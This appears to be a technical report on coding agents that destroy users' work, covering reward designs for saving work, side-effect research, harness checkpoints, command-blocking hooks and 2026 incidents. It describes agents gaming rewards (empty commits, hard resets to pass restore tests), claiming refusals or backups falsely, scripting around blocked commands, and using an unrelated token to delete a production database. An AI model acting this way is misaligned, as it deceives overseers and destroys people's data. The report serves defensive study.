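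Compiling in a separate folder catches a mistake that a check for commits would miss. If the agent forgot to add a new source file to git, the project might compile in the original folder but fail in the exported copy.

With this system, Qwen3.8-27B passed 55.71% of the tests on ProgramBench, a benchmark of the same kind of task, compared with 34.87% in Claude Code. Yang and colleagues' trained version rose from 42.84% to 56.25%. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the rollback, because the new system also separated analysis, coding and review into different sessions. The trained version scored 43.49% with one round, almost the same as in Claude Code, and 54.13% with three. Repeated review probably accounts for much of the gain, while the rollback kept a bad round from ruining the good ones before it. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gained only 1.3 percentage points.

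### What earlier research measured

Researchers tried to make learning agents avoid irreversible actions well before language models edited code. Their methods are useful here because they reward an agent for being able to return to an earlier state, whichever command makes that possible.

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, wanted robots to practise without a person putting everything back after each attempt. They trained two policies, or rules for choosing actions. The forward policy performs the task and the reset policy returns to the starting position. Before the forward policy takes an action a in state s, the system checks

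Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

Q_reset is the reset policy's expected total future reward after the action. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, Q_reset is the probability that the reset succeeds. If Q_reset is too low, the system cancels the action and the reset policy takes over.

In a small grid with squares the agent could not leave, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 reduced the number of manual resets by 78% without increasing the time needed to solve the task. In a simulation where a robot arm pushes a puck, the method matched the reward of ordinary training with half as many manual resets. For a simulated running robot that could fall off a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many and ended with a higher reward. Early in training, though, the reset policy could miss a dangerous state because it had not yet learned which states it could return from.

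For a coding agent, the check would reject `git clean -fd` if the only copy of the user's notes was untracked. After a snapshot of the notes, the probability of getting back to a state that includes them would be close to 1, and the check would allow the same command. If rejected commands slowed the agent down, training could therefore teach it to save first. The state to return to would have to include anything the user had added since the start, because a reset policy that restored the original project would remove those additions.

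Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied how to choose the right comparison. Relative reachability penalizes an agent for making states unreachable that would otherwise have been reachable. In its simplest form, the penalty is

penalty = (1/N) × Σₓ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

Here, s is the current state and b is the baseline it is compared with. The sum covers all N possible states x, and R(b, x) is 1 if the agent can get from b to x and 0 if it can't. The agent's reward is the task reward minus a multiple of this penalty. Suppose somebody might want any of four versions of a project, and two of them need `scripts/import.py`. If `git clean` deletes the only copy, the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If the agent saved a snapshot of the file first, the penalty is 0 because it can still get to all four versions.

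The baseline determines whether the agent is penalized for other people's actions. Suppose the user deletes an old draft while the agent is working. If the baseline is the project as it was at the start, the agent is penalized for the deletion, which gives it a reason to prevent the deletion or keep a secret copy. If the baseline is the project as it would now be without the agent, the draft is missing from both the baseline and the actual project, so the agent isn't penalized. In a set of small gridworlds designed to reveal such incentives, relative reachability with a suitable baseline was the only penalty tested that produced the desired behaviour every time.

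Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a related method called attainable utility preservation. Instead of counting reachable states, it compares how well the agent could still pursue n other goals:

penalty = (1/n) × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Qᵢ is the reward the agent could expect for goal i after the action. In gridworlds, the penalty made agents more careful even when Turner and colleagues generated the other goals at random. Random goals are attractive for programming because nobody can list every version of a project that a user might want. But the absolute value also penalizes gains, so an agent might avoid installing a tool that would make other work easier. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* compares relative reachability with attainable utility preservation and examines three baselines: the starting state, the state if the agent had never acted, and the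 state if it had skipped only its latest action.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that a reward for keeping options open can also make an agent interfere with other people. Their reward depends on whether the agent could still complete possible future tasks, so an agent in a shared repository might restore a module that the user removed on purpose, in case a future task needs it.

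These methods all need some way to tell which states an agent can return to. Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed learning this from the order of events in *There Is No Turning Back* (2021). If people see a glass whole and then broken, but never broken and then whole, breaking it is probably irreversible. The method trains a classifier on pairs of observations from the agent's own experience to predict which came first, so nobody has to label any action. The estimate for an action that leads from s to s′ is

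reversibility = P(s appears later than s′ | both appear within a fixed period)

If the agent goes from s to s′ and back to s, then s comes once before s′ and once after it. An action that the agent can always reverse therefore scores at least about 0.5, and a score near 0 suggests that the agent can't undo the action. The agent can use the score to avoid actions with low scores while exploring, or to reject them altogether. Grinsztajn and colleagues tested the method in several environments, including Sokoban, a puzzle game in which pushing a box into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In simple artificial tasks, agents learned to avoid failure and side effects entirely, even without the task's reward.

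*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes the fixed period, which can miss a way back that takes many steps, and the use of one threshold for every situation. Git adds another difficulty, because if agents in the training data never restored a snapshot, the estimate would treat every deletion as irreversible, even those with a perfect backup. The opposite mistake is less likely but more dangerous. If an agent had often deleted and regenerated a build folder, the classifier might score `rm -rf` as reversible in a folder that held the only copy of someone's notes.

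Since 2025, researchers have applied these ideas to language-model agents mainly by classifying actions or trying to prevent harmful ones. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which a harness can always roll back by truncating it, from the outside world, where only some actions can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes reversibility classes for agents' actions and cites both the robot experiments and relative reachability. *POLAR* (2026), on preventing risky tool calls, cites the work on the order of events. The original research on learning without resets also continues, for example in *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026). No published work appears to have trained a language-model coding agent with any of the methods above, although a company could have done this without disclosing it.

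### Three possible rewards

The following rewards are illustrations, and nobody has published results for them. All three would be added to ordinary task training:

- **Commit bonus:** the agent gets a fixed bonus if it makes a commit before a risky command.
- **Restore test:** at a random moment, the environment restores the agent's latest recovery point in a separate folder and measures how much of the current work is there.
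- **Fault test:** the environment destroys some of the work, lets the agent continue, and rewards it for what it recovers.

Suppose the user has an unsaved edit to `README.md` when a rollout starts. The agent changes `config.py`, creates `scripts/import.py`, and is about to run a batch edit. The three pieces of work are equally valuable. The restore test and the fault test both happen to fall just before the batch edit, and the fault test deletes `scripts/import.py`.

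| What the agent does | Commit bonus | Restore test | Fault test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes an empty commit before the batch edit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Saves everything at the start and never again | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Runs `git commit -a` before the batch edit | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Takes a snapshot that includes new files before the batch edit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The commit bonus is the same for an empty commit as for a useful snapshot. An empty commit is also the quickest option, so a penalty for long rollouts would favour it. The developer could require each commit to contain a change, but the agent could meet that requirement by adding a space to a comment. Rewarding every commit would be worse, because the agent could then collect the bonus repeatedly.

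The restore test handles empty commits and stale snapshots correctly. It also gives partial credit, so an agent that already runs `git commit -a` can score higher by also committing new files. Because the agent can't predict when the test will happen, it has to keep its recovery point up to date.

The test is still easy to game if the grader compares the recovery point with whatever is in the folder at that moment. An agent could run `git reset --hard` and `git clean -fd` to make the folder match the latest commit, and it would get full marks after destroying the work it was supposed to protect. The grader therefore has to compare the recovery point with the environment's own record of what the user and the agent have written. If the grader skipped ignored files, an agent could also add `scripts/` to `.gitignore` to avoid having to save it. To prevent this, the developer should decide at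 the start which files count.

Some files should not be in the snapshot. If the reward counted `.env` as valuable work, the agent would learn to copy passwords into git. The developer could leave such files out of the score and subtract points if the snapshot contained a planted password.

The fault test is the closest to what a user wants, since the agent has to notice the loss and repair it. In the table, it gives the agent that ran `git commit -a` nothing, because the deleted file was the one it had not saved. If the fault had destroyed the edit to `README.md`, that agent would have received the full reward. Over many rollouts, the average is

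expected fault reward = Σᵢ pᵢ × sᵢ × uᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the fault hits piece i, sᵢ is 1 if the latest recovery point contains its current version and 0 otherwise, and uᵢ is the probability that the agent notices the loss and restores the piece correctly. If each file is equally likely to be hit and the agent always restores what it can, the averages for the five rows are 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. These are exactly the scores of the restore test, which gets them from a single rollout. The fault test needs more rollouts to reach the same averages, but it also teaches the agent to restore files.

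An agent could exploit the fault test by deleting a file itself and then "recovering" it. The environment should therefore reward recovery only from losses that the environment caused, and subtract reward for any work the agent destroyed. An agent can also often retype a short file from its context, which recovers the work but teaches the agent nothing about saving. Faults should therefore also hit files that are too long to retype, files that the agent has never opened, and files that it read before compaction removed them from its context.

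Graders should check the files in both tests and ignore the agent's claims about them. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents recognize when not to act, reports that some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. An agent could also claim to have made a backup when it hadn't.

### How often should the agent save?

Without a cost for saving, the restore test favours a snapshot after every edit. This may be fine in a small project, but it wastes time and disk space in a large one. Let c be the cost of a snapshot, p the probability that the next step destroys unsaved work, and L the value of that work. Saving is worthwhile if

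p × L > c

If a snapshot takes two seconds and two hours of work are at stake, saving first is worthwhile when the chance of losing that work is greater than 2/7,200, or one in 3,600. Most batch edits by an agent probably carry a higher risk than this, so a developer should keep the penalty for snapshots very small. A penalty that treats a snapshot like any other step could easily outweigh the apparent value of the protection in training, where the files belong to nobody.

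Combining the saving reward with the task reward raises the same difficulties as in the shop example. If the tasks are too hard for the agent to pass the tests, a developer could add separate exercises in which the agent only has to prepare for a batch edit and recover from it.

If a model almost never takes snapshots, the developer could first train it on recorded runs, much as Yang and colleagues did, but keep only runs that pass both the project's tests and a restore test. Some of the recorded runs would have to come from an agent explicitly instructed to save. If the developer removed those instructions from the training examples, the model might learn to save without being told. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen the habit.

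### Would the habit carry over to unfamiliar commands?

The commit bonus depends on a list of risky commands. An agent could learn to save before `git reset --hard`, `git clean` and `rm -rf` without learning what they have in common. It would then fail to save before running the Python command that emptied the files in Antigravity.

The restore test doesn't need a list, because the random moment isn't tied to any command. The agent does best by saving whenever enough valuable work has accumulated, and this protects the work from dangers nobody thought of. The fault test has the same advantage if the faults come at random, but if they always follow certain commands, the agent can learn those commands instead. These are predictions from the design of the rewards, and a trained model might find another pattern.

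A developer could find out by training three copies of the same model, one with each reward, and a fourth on the tasks alone. During training, work would disappear only through git commands and `rm`. The tests would use other causes:

- a Python script that opens a file for writing before reading it
- `sed -i` with a pattern that matches too much
- `mv`, which can replace an existing file without asking
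- `rsync --delete`, which removes files that are missing from the source folder
- a code generator that writes over edited files

For each test, the environment would record whether a complete and current recovery point existed just before the damage, and how much work survived at the end. Comparing the two would show whether an agent had failed to save or failed to restore. The tests should also include harmless commands that look dangerous, such as `git clean -n`, which only lists the files that would be deleted. An agent that saved before this command but not before `mv`, which can overwrite files, would probably have learned to react to the word "clean".

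A project without a git repository would be a harder test. An agent that had learned the purpose of saving could copy the files to another folder before a batch edit. One that had learned only a sequence of git commands would get an error, or might run `git init` and leave an unrequested repository in the user's folder.

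## Can the tool protect the work instead of the model?

A model trained to save its work could still fail to do so in a project without git, or before a command it doesn't recognize as risky. A harness can avoid both problems by taking snapshots itself.

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems that can return an agent to an earlier state. Some save only the agent's records, such as its conversation and its list of finished tasks, so rolling back doesn't restore any files. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cline usually save the project's files. Others save a whole machine, including its running programs.

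### How a shadow repository works

OpenDev, an open-source terminal agent, has two ways to undo file changes. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes the simpler one as a log that keeps up to 50 entries in memory. When the agent's editing tools change or delete a file, OpenDev stores the old content, and the undo command reverses the latest entry. The log doesn't record file changes made by shell commands, such as `npm install` rewriting `package-lock.json`.

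To cover those changes, OpenDev also keeps a shadow repository, a separate git repository for checkpoints that never touches the user's own history. It works like this:

1. OpenDev creates the repository in `~/.opendev/snapshot/`, outside the project.
2. It copies the project's ignore rules, which keeps build output out of the snapshots.
3. At each step that changes files, it runs `git add .` and `git write-tree` on the project's files, but stores the objects in the shadow repository. It records the hash of the resulting tree with the session.
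4. When the user types `/undo`, OpenDev compares the current files with the saved tree and lists those that differ.
5. It restores each of them with `git checkout <hash> -- <file>`.
6. A scheduled cleanup runs `git gc --prune=7.days`.

For a project called `shop`, step 3 amounts to these two commands:

```
git --git-dir="$HOME/.opendev/snapshot/shop" --work-tree=. add .
git --git-dir="$HOME/.opendev/snapshot/shop" --work-tree=. write-tree
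```

OpenDev records each snapshot's hash in its own session file, where git doesn't look for references, so git's cleanup can delete the snapshot after about a week.

Restoring whole files is also less precise than reversing the agent's diff. If the user edits `settings.py` after the snapshot, step 5 discards that edit along with the agent's. A file the agent created after the snapshot has no earlier version to check out, so undoing the step means deleting it.

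A shadow repository has an advantage over a private reference in the user's own repository because it is stored outside the project. It survives if an agent deletes the project folder, including `.git`, and `git filter-repo` can't alter it. In the rewritten-history case, it could have restored the files as they were just before the rewrite, but not the 25 or so missing commits, because it stores the state of the files at each step and no copy of the project's history.

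These snapshots leave out ignored files, so `git clean -fdx` would still destroy the only copy of `.env`, and they don't cover files outside the project. Bui therefore overstates their coverage in writing that they "make all filesystem changes reversible". Docker's agent has similar gaps because it also copies the project's ignore rules, and it skips new files larger than 2 MiB, according to Docker's *Snapshots*.

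### What four products save

Claude Code and Cursor base their checkpoints mainly on the agent's own edits. Cline, an agent that runs inside code editors, and Hermes, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, use shadow repositories. The details below come from the companies' documentation, except for when Cursor saves, which is explained in a reply in the forum thread *Cursor 3*, and Cline's lack of a default limit on how long it keeps checkpoints, which Wu and colleagues report.

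| Product | When it saves | What it saves | Are changes by shell commands covered? | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Before each user prompt | Files that its editing tools change | No | 100 checkpoints per session, about 30 days |
| Cursor | At each prompt for which the agent changes code | The agent's changes | Not stated | Automatic cleanup |
| Cline | After each file edit or command | The project's files, including untracked ones | Yes | No default limit |
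| Hermes | Before a file edit or a recognized destructive command, at most once per folder and turn | The project's files, except those over 10 MB | Only if the command is on a list | 20 checkpoints per project, 500 MB in total |

Claude Code's checkpoints are good for undoing an edit that the user dislikes, but they do little against the accidents in this report. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* says that they track only edits made with the Write, Edit and NotebookEdit tools. Rewinding does not restore work lost to a hard reset or a Python script that empties files, because both run through the shell. Anthropic also warns that rewinding usually doesn't undo edits by subagents, and it recommends git for those. In *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, a user reports the same problem in Cursor. Cursor also tracks only the agent's changes, not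 the user's manual edits, which often have no other copy.

Cline has the widest coverage of the four. According to Cline's *Checkpoints*, it commits the state of the files after every tool use, so it doesn't need to predict which command will be destructive. The snapshot after one step is also the recovery point for the next, but it doesn't include any edits made in between. If Cline finishes a step at 10:00, the user types until 10:40, and the agent then runs `git restore`, the newest snapshot is 40 minutes old and contains none of the user's new text. Cline also warns that checkpoints can take a lot of storage and slow it down in very large repositories.

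Hermes closes this gap by saving just before a risky action, but it relies on a list of commands to identify one. The list in Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* includes `rm`, `mv`, `sed -i` and `git` with `reset`, `clean` or `checkout`, but not Python or `git restore`, the command that erased the bibliography entries in Cursor. Hermes also saves at most one checkpoint per turn. If it spends an hour writing a module and then deletes it by mistake in the same turn, the checkpoint contains the project from before the module existed.

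Restoring can be as difficult as saving. By default, Hermes tries to keep the user's own edits during a rollback. It records a hash of each file it writes with its editing tools, then skips any file that no longer matches its hash or that it never wrote. This works well when the user has since improved a file. It works less well if Hermes has edited `app.js` and a `git reset --hard` then discards the user's changes to `notes.md`. The checkpoint contains those changes, but under the documented rule a plain `/rollback 1` would skip `notes.md` because Hermes never wrote it. The user would have to restore the file by name or add `--all`, which also overwrites edits the user wants to keep. Hermes lists the skipped files, so an attentive user should notice.

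Some products leave checkpoints off by default. Nous Research does this in Hermes because, it says, most users never roll back and the storage adds up. Google's *Checkpointing* gives the same default for Gemini CLI. This is a reasonable way to save disk space, but it protects only users who turn checkpoints on before an accident. Hermes also runs a command even if the snapshot before it fails. A stricter harness could refuse to run a destructive command until it has saved the files.

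A checkpoint is of little use if the user can't restore it. In *Restore Checkpoint button missing in local Agent chat despite checkpoints on disk*, a Cursor user found about 69 checkpoint folders on the computer but no button to restore any of them. According to a reply in *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, Cursor's cloud agents have no such button by design because their changes are on a remote machine.

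Harnesses can also lose the user's work. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, Cursor's staff say that checkpoints use neither command, so the fault was in some other part of the editor. A harness that stores its checkpoints in a shadow repository at least has no reason to run such commands on the user's files when it saves a checkpoint.

### Do agents obey written rules?

The easiest safeguard to add is a sentence such as "never run `git reset --hard`" in an instruction file. An instruction file is a text file, usually called `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, that the harness adds to the model's input at the start of every session.

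Such rules can fail. The Cursor user who lost work to parallel subagents had already written rules for the agent. Bui writes that instructions which work in the first few turns are "routinely violated after 30 or more tool calls", when dozens of command outputs separate them from the model's current step. This is a developer's experience with one harness, and Bui gives no counts. To counter the problem, OpenDev inserts a short reminder just before the model has to decide. It limits how often each reminder appears, because models start to ignore one that comes every turn.

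The best evidence that agents do follow these files comes from an experiment on coding style. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) used 40 small Python projects built so that the instruction file contradicted the code. For example, the file might specify `print` while every existing module used `logging`. Claude Code and Codex CLI each added a feature to every project four times. In two of those runs, the user's own instruction file included an extra sentence telling the agent to follow the existing code where the documentation disagreed with it, and to report the disagreement.

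Adding the single sentence raised the share of the agents' choices that matched the existing code from 4.2% to 91.4%. Without it, 90.1% matched the outdated file.

The experiment did not test destructive commands, though. Each run was also one short task, so the results don't contradict Bui's experience that rules lose their effect in long sessions. Even if a ban on hard resets worked as well as the sentence in the experiment, it would fail about once in every 12 decisions. That rate is acceptable for logging style, but too high when a failure could destroy the only copy of somebody's work.

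Xu and Wu attribute the result to developers training models to give tool output less authority than instructions. A model receives the instruction file as an instruction and the content of a source file as tool output. If this is right, a ban on `git restore` in the instruction file should outweigh the hint about that command in the output of `git status`, so the ban is worth including.

Obeying the file can break working code when the file is wrong. In 20 of its 80 runs without the extra sentence, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the outdated instructions, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

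### Blocking the command

A harness can also refuse to run a command, regardless of what the model has read or forgotten. Anthropic added such blocks to Claude Code's auto mode in version 2.1.183, released on 19 June 2026 according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.182 to v2.1.183 Major Updates* (2026). Auto mode replaces most requests for the user's permission with a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe ones.

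The release note from Anthropic lists three kinds of block:

- Claude Code blocks `git reset --hard`, `git checkout -- .`, `git clean -fd` and `git stash drop` unless the user asked to discard local work.
- It blocks `git commit --amend` unless the agent made that commit in the current session.
- It blocks `terraform destroy` and two similar commands, which delete cloud servers and other infrastructure, unless the user asked for that specific set of resources to go.

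The harness can easily check the rule on `--amend` because it has a record of the agent's commits, but the rule on discarding work needs interpretation. If a user types "undo that" and the agent tries a hard reset that would also erase two hours of the user's own edits, the user has arguably asked to discard something, but probably not those edits.

Users can add blocks of their own with a pre-command hook, a script that the harness runs before each command. (It is unrelated to git's own hooks, which run inside git.) In OpenDev, the hook receives the proposed command as JSON, and an exit code of 2 blocks it. A minimal version could look like this, although the field names differ between harnesses:

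```
import json, sys

command = json.load(sys.stdin)["tool_input"]["command"]
if "git reset --hard" in command:
    print("Save the uncommitted changes first.", file=sys.stderr)
    sys.exit(2)
```

The script looks only at the text of the command, so it makes mistakes in both directions:

| Command | Effect on uncommitted work | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| `git reset --hard` | Discards edits to tracked files | Yes |
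| `git -C shop reset --hard` | Does the same in the folder `shop` | No |
| `git restore .` | Discards unstaged edits | No |
| `python cleanup.py` | Depends on the script | No |
| `git commit -m "Explain git reset --hard"` | Destroys nothing | Yes |

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Aliabadi, 2026) describes two of these mistakes in a more elaborate hook, used in a personal repository of notes and scripts that three agent tools edited every day. The hook missed hard resets that had an option such as `-C` before `reset`, and it blocked a harmless documentation edit because the edit quoted a forbidden command.

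In 74 recorded Claude Code sessions, the hook blocked all four attempted force pushes and 13 of 19 recursive deletions. The counts don't show whether the hook missed the other six deletions or was designed to allow them, or how many of the blocked commands would have destroyed anything. Aliabadi also cites ContextCov, a system that turns written instructions into executable checks and raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%.

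Aliabadi then recreated a situation in which an agent had once wiped uncommitted notes with a hard reset after an interrupted rebase. Claude Sonnet 5.5 faced it three times with the hook and three times without. In all six runs, it inspected the changes and saved them to a patch file before resolving the problem. It never tried the reset, so the hook had nothing to block, and the agent showed the habit of saving in advance even without the hook. Six runs in one repository are weak evidence, because a model that tried a hard reset 39% of the time would still avoid it in all six runs about 5% of the time. The original accident may also have involved a different model, since Aliabadi's earlier incidents happened with Claude Opus models and in Antigravity.

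Aliabadi's automation also caused trouble. A background timer ran a git command that stashes local edits, pulls new commits and reapplies the edits. It did this 197 times, sometimes creating conflicts in the middle of an agent's work, until Aliabadi made the timer pause during sessions.

### Blocking the result on the server

Branch protection on the server guards against force pushes better than a hook does. When a branch is protected on a host such as GitHub, the server rejects any push whose new tip doesn't descend from the old one, because accepting it would drop commits from the branch. Teams that run their own git server can get the same effect for all branches by enabling `receive.denyNonFastForwards`.

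Because the server examines the result, it doesn't matter how the agent wrote the command, whether it used a script, or which harness it ran in. The protection also covers people. But it does nothing for uncommitted work or for commits that nobody has pushed, and an agent with an administrator's access key might be able to turn it off.

An equivalent for local files is hard to build. Bui recommends taking dangerous tools away from the model instead of blocking them one call at a time, and OpenDev's planning mode gives the agent only read-only tools. But an agent that has to write code and run tests needs write access to the project, and with a shell it can delete anything it can write.

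### Enforcement or training?

Small risks add up over many sessions. If an agent loses work with probability p in each session, the chance of at least one loss in n independent sessions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent loses work in one of every 1,000 sessions, the chance that it loses work at least once in 1,000 sessions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. To get this below 1% by training alone, a developer would have to reduce the rate to about one in 100,000. Showing with 95% confidence that a model had reached that rate would take about 300,000 test sessions without a single loss. The developer would have to repeat the test for every new model.

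Sessions are not fully independent. One programmer's projects and habits may cause several losses while another has none, so 63% is too high for many people. The average is still one loss per 1,000 sessions.

In the cases it covers, a rule enforced in code works whether or not the model follows its instructions. Branch protection rejects every force push to a protected branch, even if compaction has removed the user's instructions from the model's input or a hidden instruction in a file has misled the model. Anyone can test the rule in a minute by attempting a force push.

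A list of forbidden commands covers only the losses its author thought of, and few authors would have listed the Python command in Antigravity or the copying by Codex. A list also can't include the user's wishes. In the shop example, `git checkout -- cart.py` is harmless if the file contains only the agent's failed attempt, but destructive if it also contains the user's correction. Telling these cases apart requires interpreting the request and the file's history. Anthropic uses a classifier for part of this, so its enforcement also depends on a trained model.

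How well a block works also depends on how the agent reacts to it. OpenAI's barrier test showed that some models often look for a way around barriers. If `git clean` is blocked, such an agent can delete the same files with a short script. An agent that accepts the block still has to remove its failed attempt some other way, so it needs to know how to undo its own changes.

Automatic snapshots around every step avoid the worst weakness of lists, because the harness doesn't have to know which command is dangerous. They can also work together with training. Suppose training prevents 90% of losses and snapshots recover 90% of the rest:

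| Protection | Permanent losses per session | Chance of at least one in 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| Training | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| Training and snapshots | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |

The percentages are invented. The last row assumes that snapshots work just as well on the losses that training fails to prevent, which may be optimistic. For example, many snapshots omit ignored files, and a model trained mainly on tracked source code may also fail to protect them.

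Of the three habits, saving in advance is the easiest to hand over to the harness, because copying the files before each step takes no judgment and a program does it every time. The model still has to protect whatever the harness doesn't copy, for instance by asking the user before running a cleanup that would delete an ignored `.env`.

Undoing the agent's own changes takes both the harness and the model. The harness can keep a step-by-step record that survives compaction, but the model has to handle cases where the user has since edited the same line.

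Leaving other people's changes alone depends most on the model. A harness can restore an edit the agent has overwritten, but someone has to notice that it is gone. If the agent keeps the edit, the user doesn't have to search through checkpoints for it. OpenAI's published training doesn't cover saving work in advance, which makes sense if the harness does it. But if checkpoints are turned off or the harness doesn't track shell commands, the work may not be saved at all.

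## What is lost when the damage is outside the repository?

The habits and snapshots described so far protect files, but agents also change things that git never stores. Suppose an agent is removing unused code from the online shop. The shop's database has a table of customers with a column called `phone`, and the agent concludes that nothing needs it. It deletes the code that reads the column and writes a migration, a file of instructions for changing the structure of a database:

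```
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN phone;
```

The agent commits both changes and runs the migration on the production database, the one that real customers use. The next day, the delivery company asks where the phone numbers have gone. The agent undoes its commit with `git revert`.

| After this step | Migration file | Code that reads `phone` | Production database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Absent | Present | 40,000 phone numbers |
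| Commit | Present | Absent | 40,000 phone numbers |
| Migration runs | Present | Absent | No column |
| `git revert` | Absent | Present | No column |
| New migration adds the column again | New file | Present | 40,000 empty fields |

The revert changed only files. The restored code reads a column that no longer exists, so the order page may now crash until the column is added again. Adding it stops the crash, but every field in it is empty, and without an error message the loss is harder to notice.

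Git has a complete record of the instruction that deleted the phone numbers, but it never stored the numbers themselves. The result would have been the same if the agent had worked on its own branch and taken a private snapshot before every step. Several accidents in 2026 had similar effects outside the repository, and in some of them the agent's git habits made no difference.

### A production database used as a throwaway copy

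The accident closest to the example happened to the owner of a personal website in July 2026. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, retells the owner's Reddit post. The owner had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's production database, hosted by Supabase, and let the agent run commands and fix problems in the database's structure on its own.

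The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure from a project's code. It ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of that structure. To do this, Prisma may need a shadow database, where it replays the project's migrations from the beginning. Unlike a shadow repository, which keeps files safe, a shadow database is meant to be wiped, and Prisma empties it before each replay. The agent set `--shadow-database-url` to the address of the production database, so Prisma emptied that database and started to rebuild it from an outdated folder of migrations.

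This reset all 22 tables. The site lost its user records, their reviews, almost 130 entries about software tools and 21 saved comparisons. Two tables, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, were not recreated, even as empty tables, because the old migrations did not include them. Backups and copies elsewhere restored part of the data.

Better git discipline would have helped only by keeping the migrations folder up to date, which would have let Prisma recreate the two missing tables without their rows. Checking whether the supposed shadow database already contained data would have prevented the accident, as would using a database account that could read tables but not delete them.

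The model made a small error, a wrong address in one option. Because of the permissions the owner had chosen, that error led to the loss of a whole database. Antipov also puts much of the blame on the access the agent had. The evidence is thin, though, since the report relies on the owner's post.

### The wrong state file

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers courses on data engineering. His *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes how Claude Code deleted the course platform's infrastructure on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, in February 2026. The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources, such as servers and databases, according to configuration files. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, and without that file it treats existing resources as if they did not exist.

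1. Grigorev added a new website to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform. Claude Code advised him to keep the two apart, but sharing saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. He let the agent run Terraform on a new computer. The state file was still on the old one, so Terraform began to create everything again.
3. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run. He told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those.
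4. While the agent was doing this, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison.
5. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one. Grigorev did not notice.
6. The agent said it would switch to `terraform destroy`, because Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev found this logical and let it run.

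The argument in step 6 would have been sound before step 5. The state file from the interrupted run listed the new duplicates, but the old one listed the real course platform, so the command deleted the production database, the servers and the network connecting them.

The small setup mistake on the new laptop, to which Fortune (2026) attributes the accident, explains the duplicates but not the deletion. While the old state file was missing, Terraform had no record of the course platform, so `terraform destroy` would have left it alone. The platform was in danger once the file was restored and the agent used it for something other than comparison.

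Grigorev expected to find a snapshot from the previous night, but the automated snapshots had disappeared along with the database. He upgraded his support plan to get a faster response, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS's support staff found a snapshot that was not visible in his account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 answers from students.

If the state file had been in the Git repository, a fresh clone on the new computer would have included it and Terraform would not have created the duplicates. Many teams keep state files out of Git because they can contain passwords and quickly go out of date when several people work on the same infrastructure. After the deletion, Grigorev could rebuild much of the infrastructure fairly quickly with Terraform because the configuration files described it completely, but those files did not contain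 the two and a half years of homework.

The request in step 3 has the same form as OpenAI's reversion test, but no git diff could show what the agent had created. The best record was the state file from the interrupted run, which the agent replaced. A copy of that file would have helped only if the agent or Grigorev had realized it was the one to use.

The simplest check was to read the list of resources before deleting them. Terraform prints this list and by default waits for a "yes", but Grigorev's timeline refers to an "auto-approve" command, which skips that confirmation. The duplicates were also at most about an hour old, so anything that had existed before that evening could not be one of them.

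### A token from an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 sent a single request to the hosting company Railway that deleted PocketOS's production database and the backups on the same volume (a virtual disk). Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, dates the deletion to 24 April.

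The agent was working in staging, a copy of the service for testing. According to a summary on bubbles.town, it ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes in production. Railway's interface carried out the request without asking for confirmation.

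The deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup outside the volume was three months old, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*, and rental companies were missing reservations and customer records they needed that weekend. Railway later recovered the data from disaster backups at another site.

The agent could have prevented the loss at three points. When it encountered the credential mismatch, it should have asked for the right credential rather than trying to fix the problem by deleting storage. When it found the token, it should have noticed that nobody had provided it for this task. Before deleting the volume, it could have looked up which environment the volume belonged to. Switching to another model in the SABER tests would not have been an obvious remedy, since Claude Opus 4.6 did the least harm of the 13 tested.

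The agent could have committed every file in the project to git without saving any of the reservations. Programmers often keep tokens out of git by listing the files that contain them in `.gitignore`, which is sensible, but an agent with access to the folder can still read those files.

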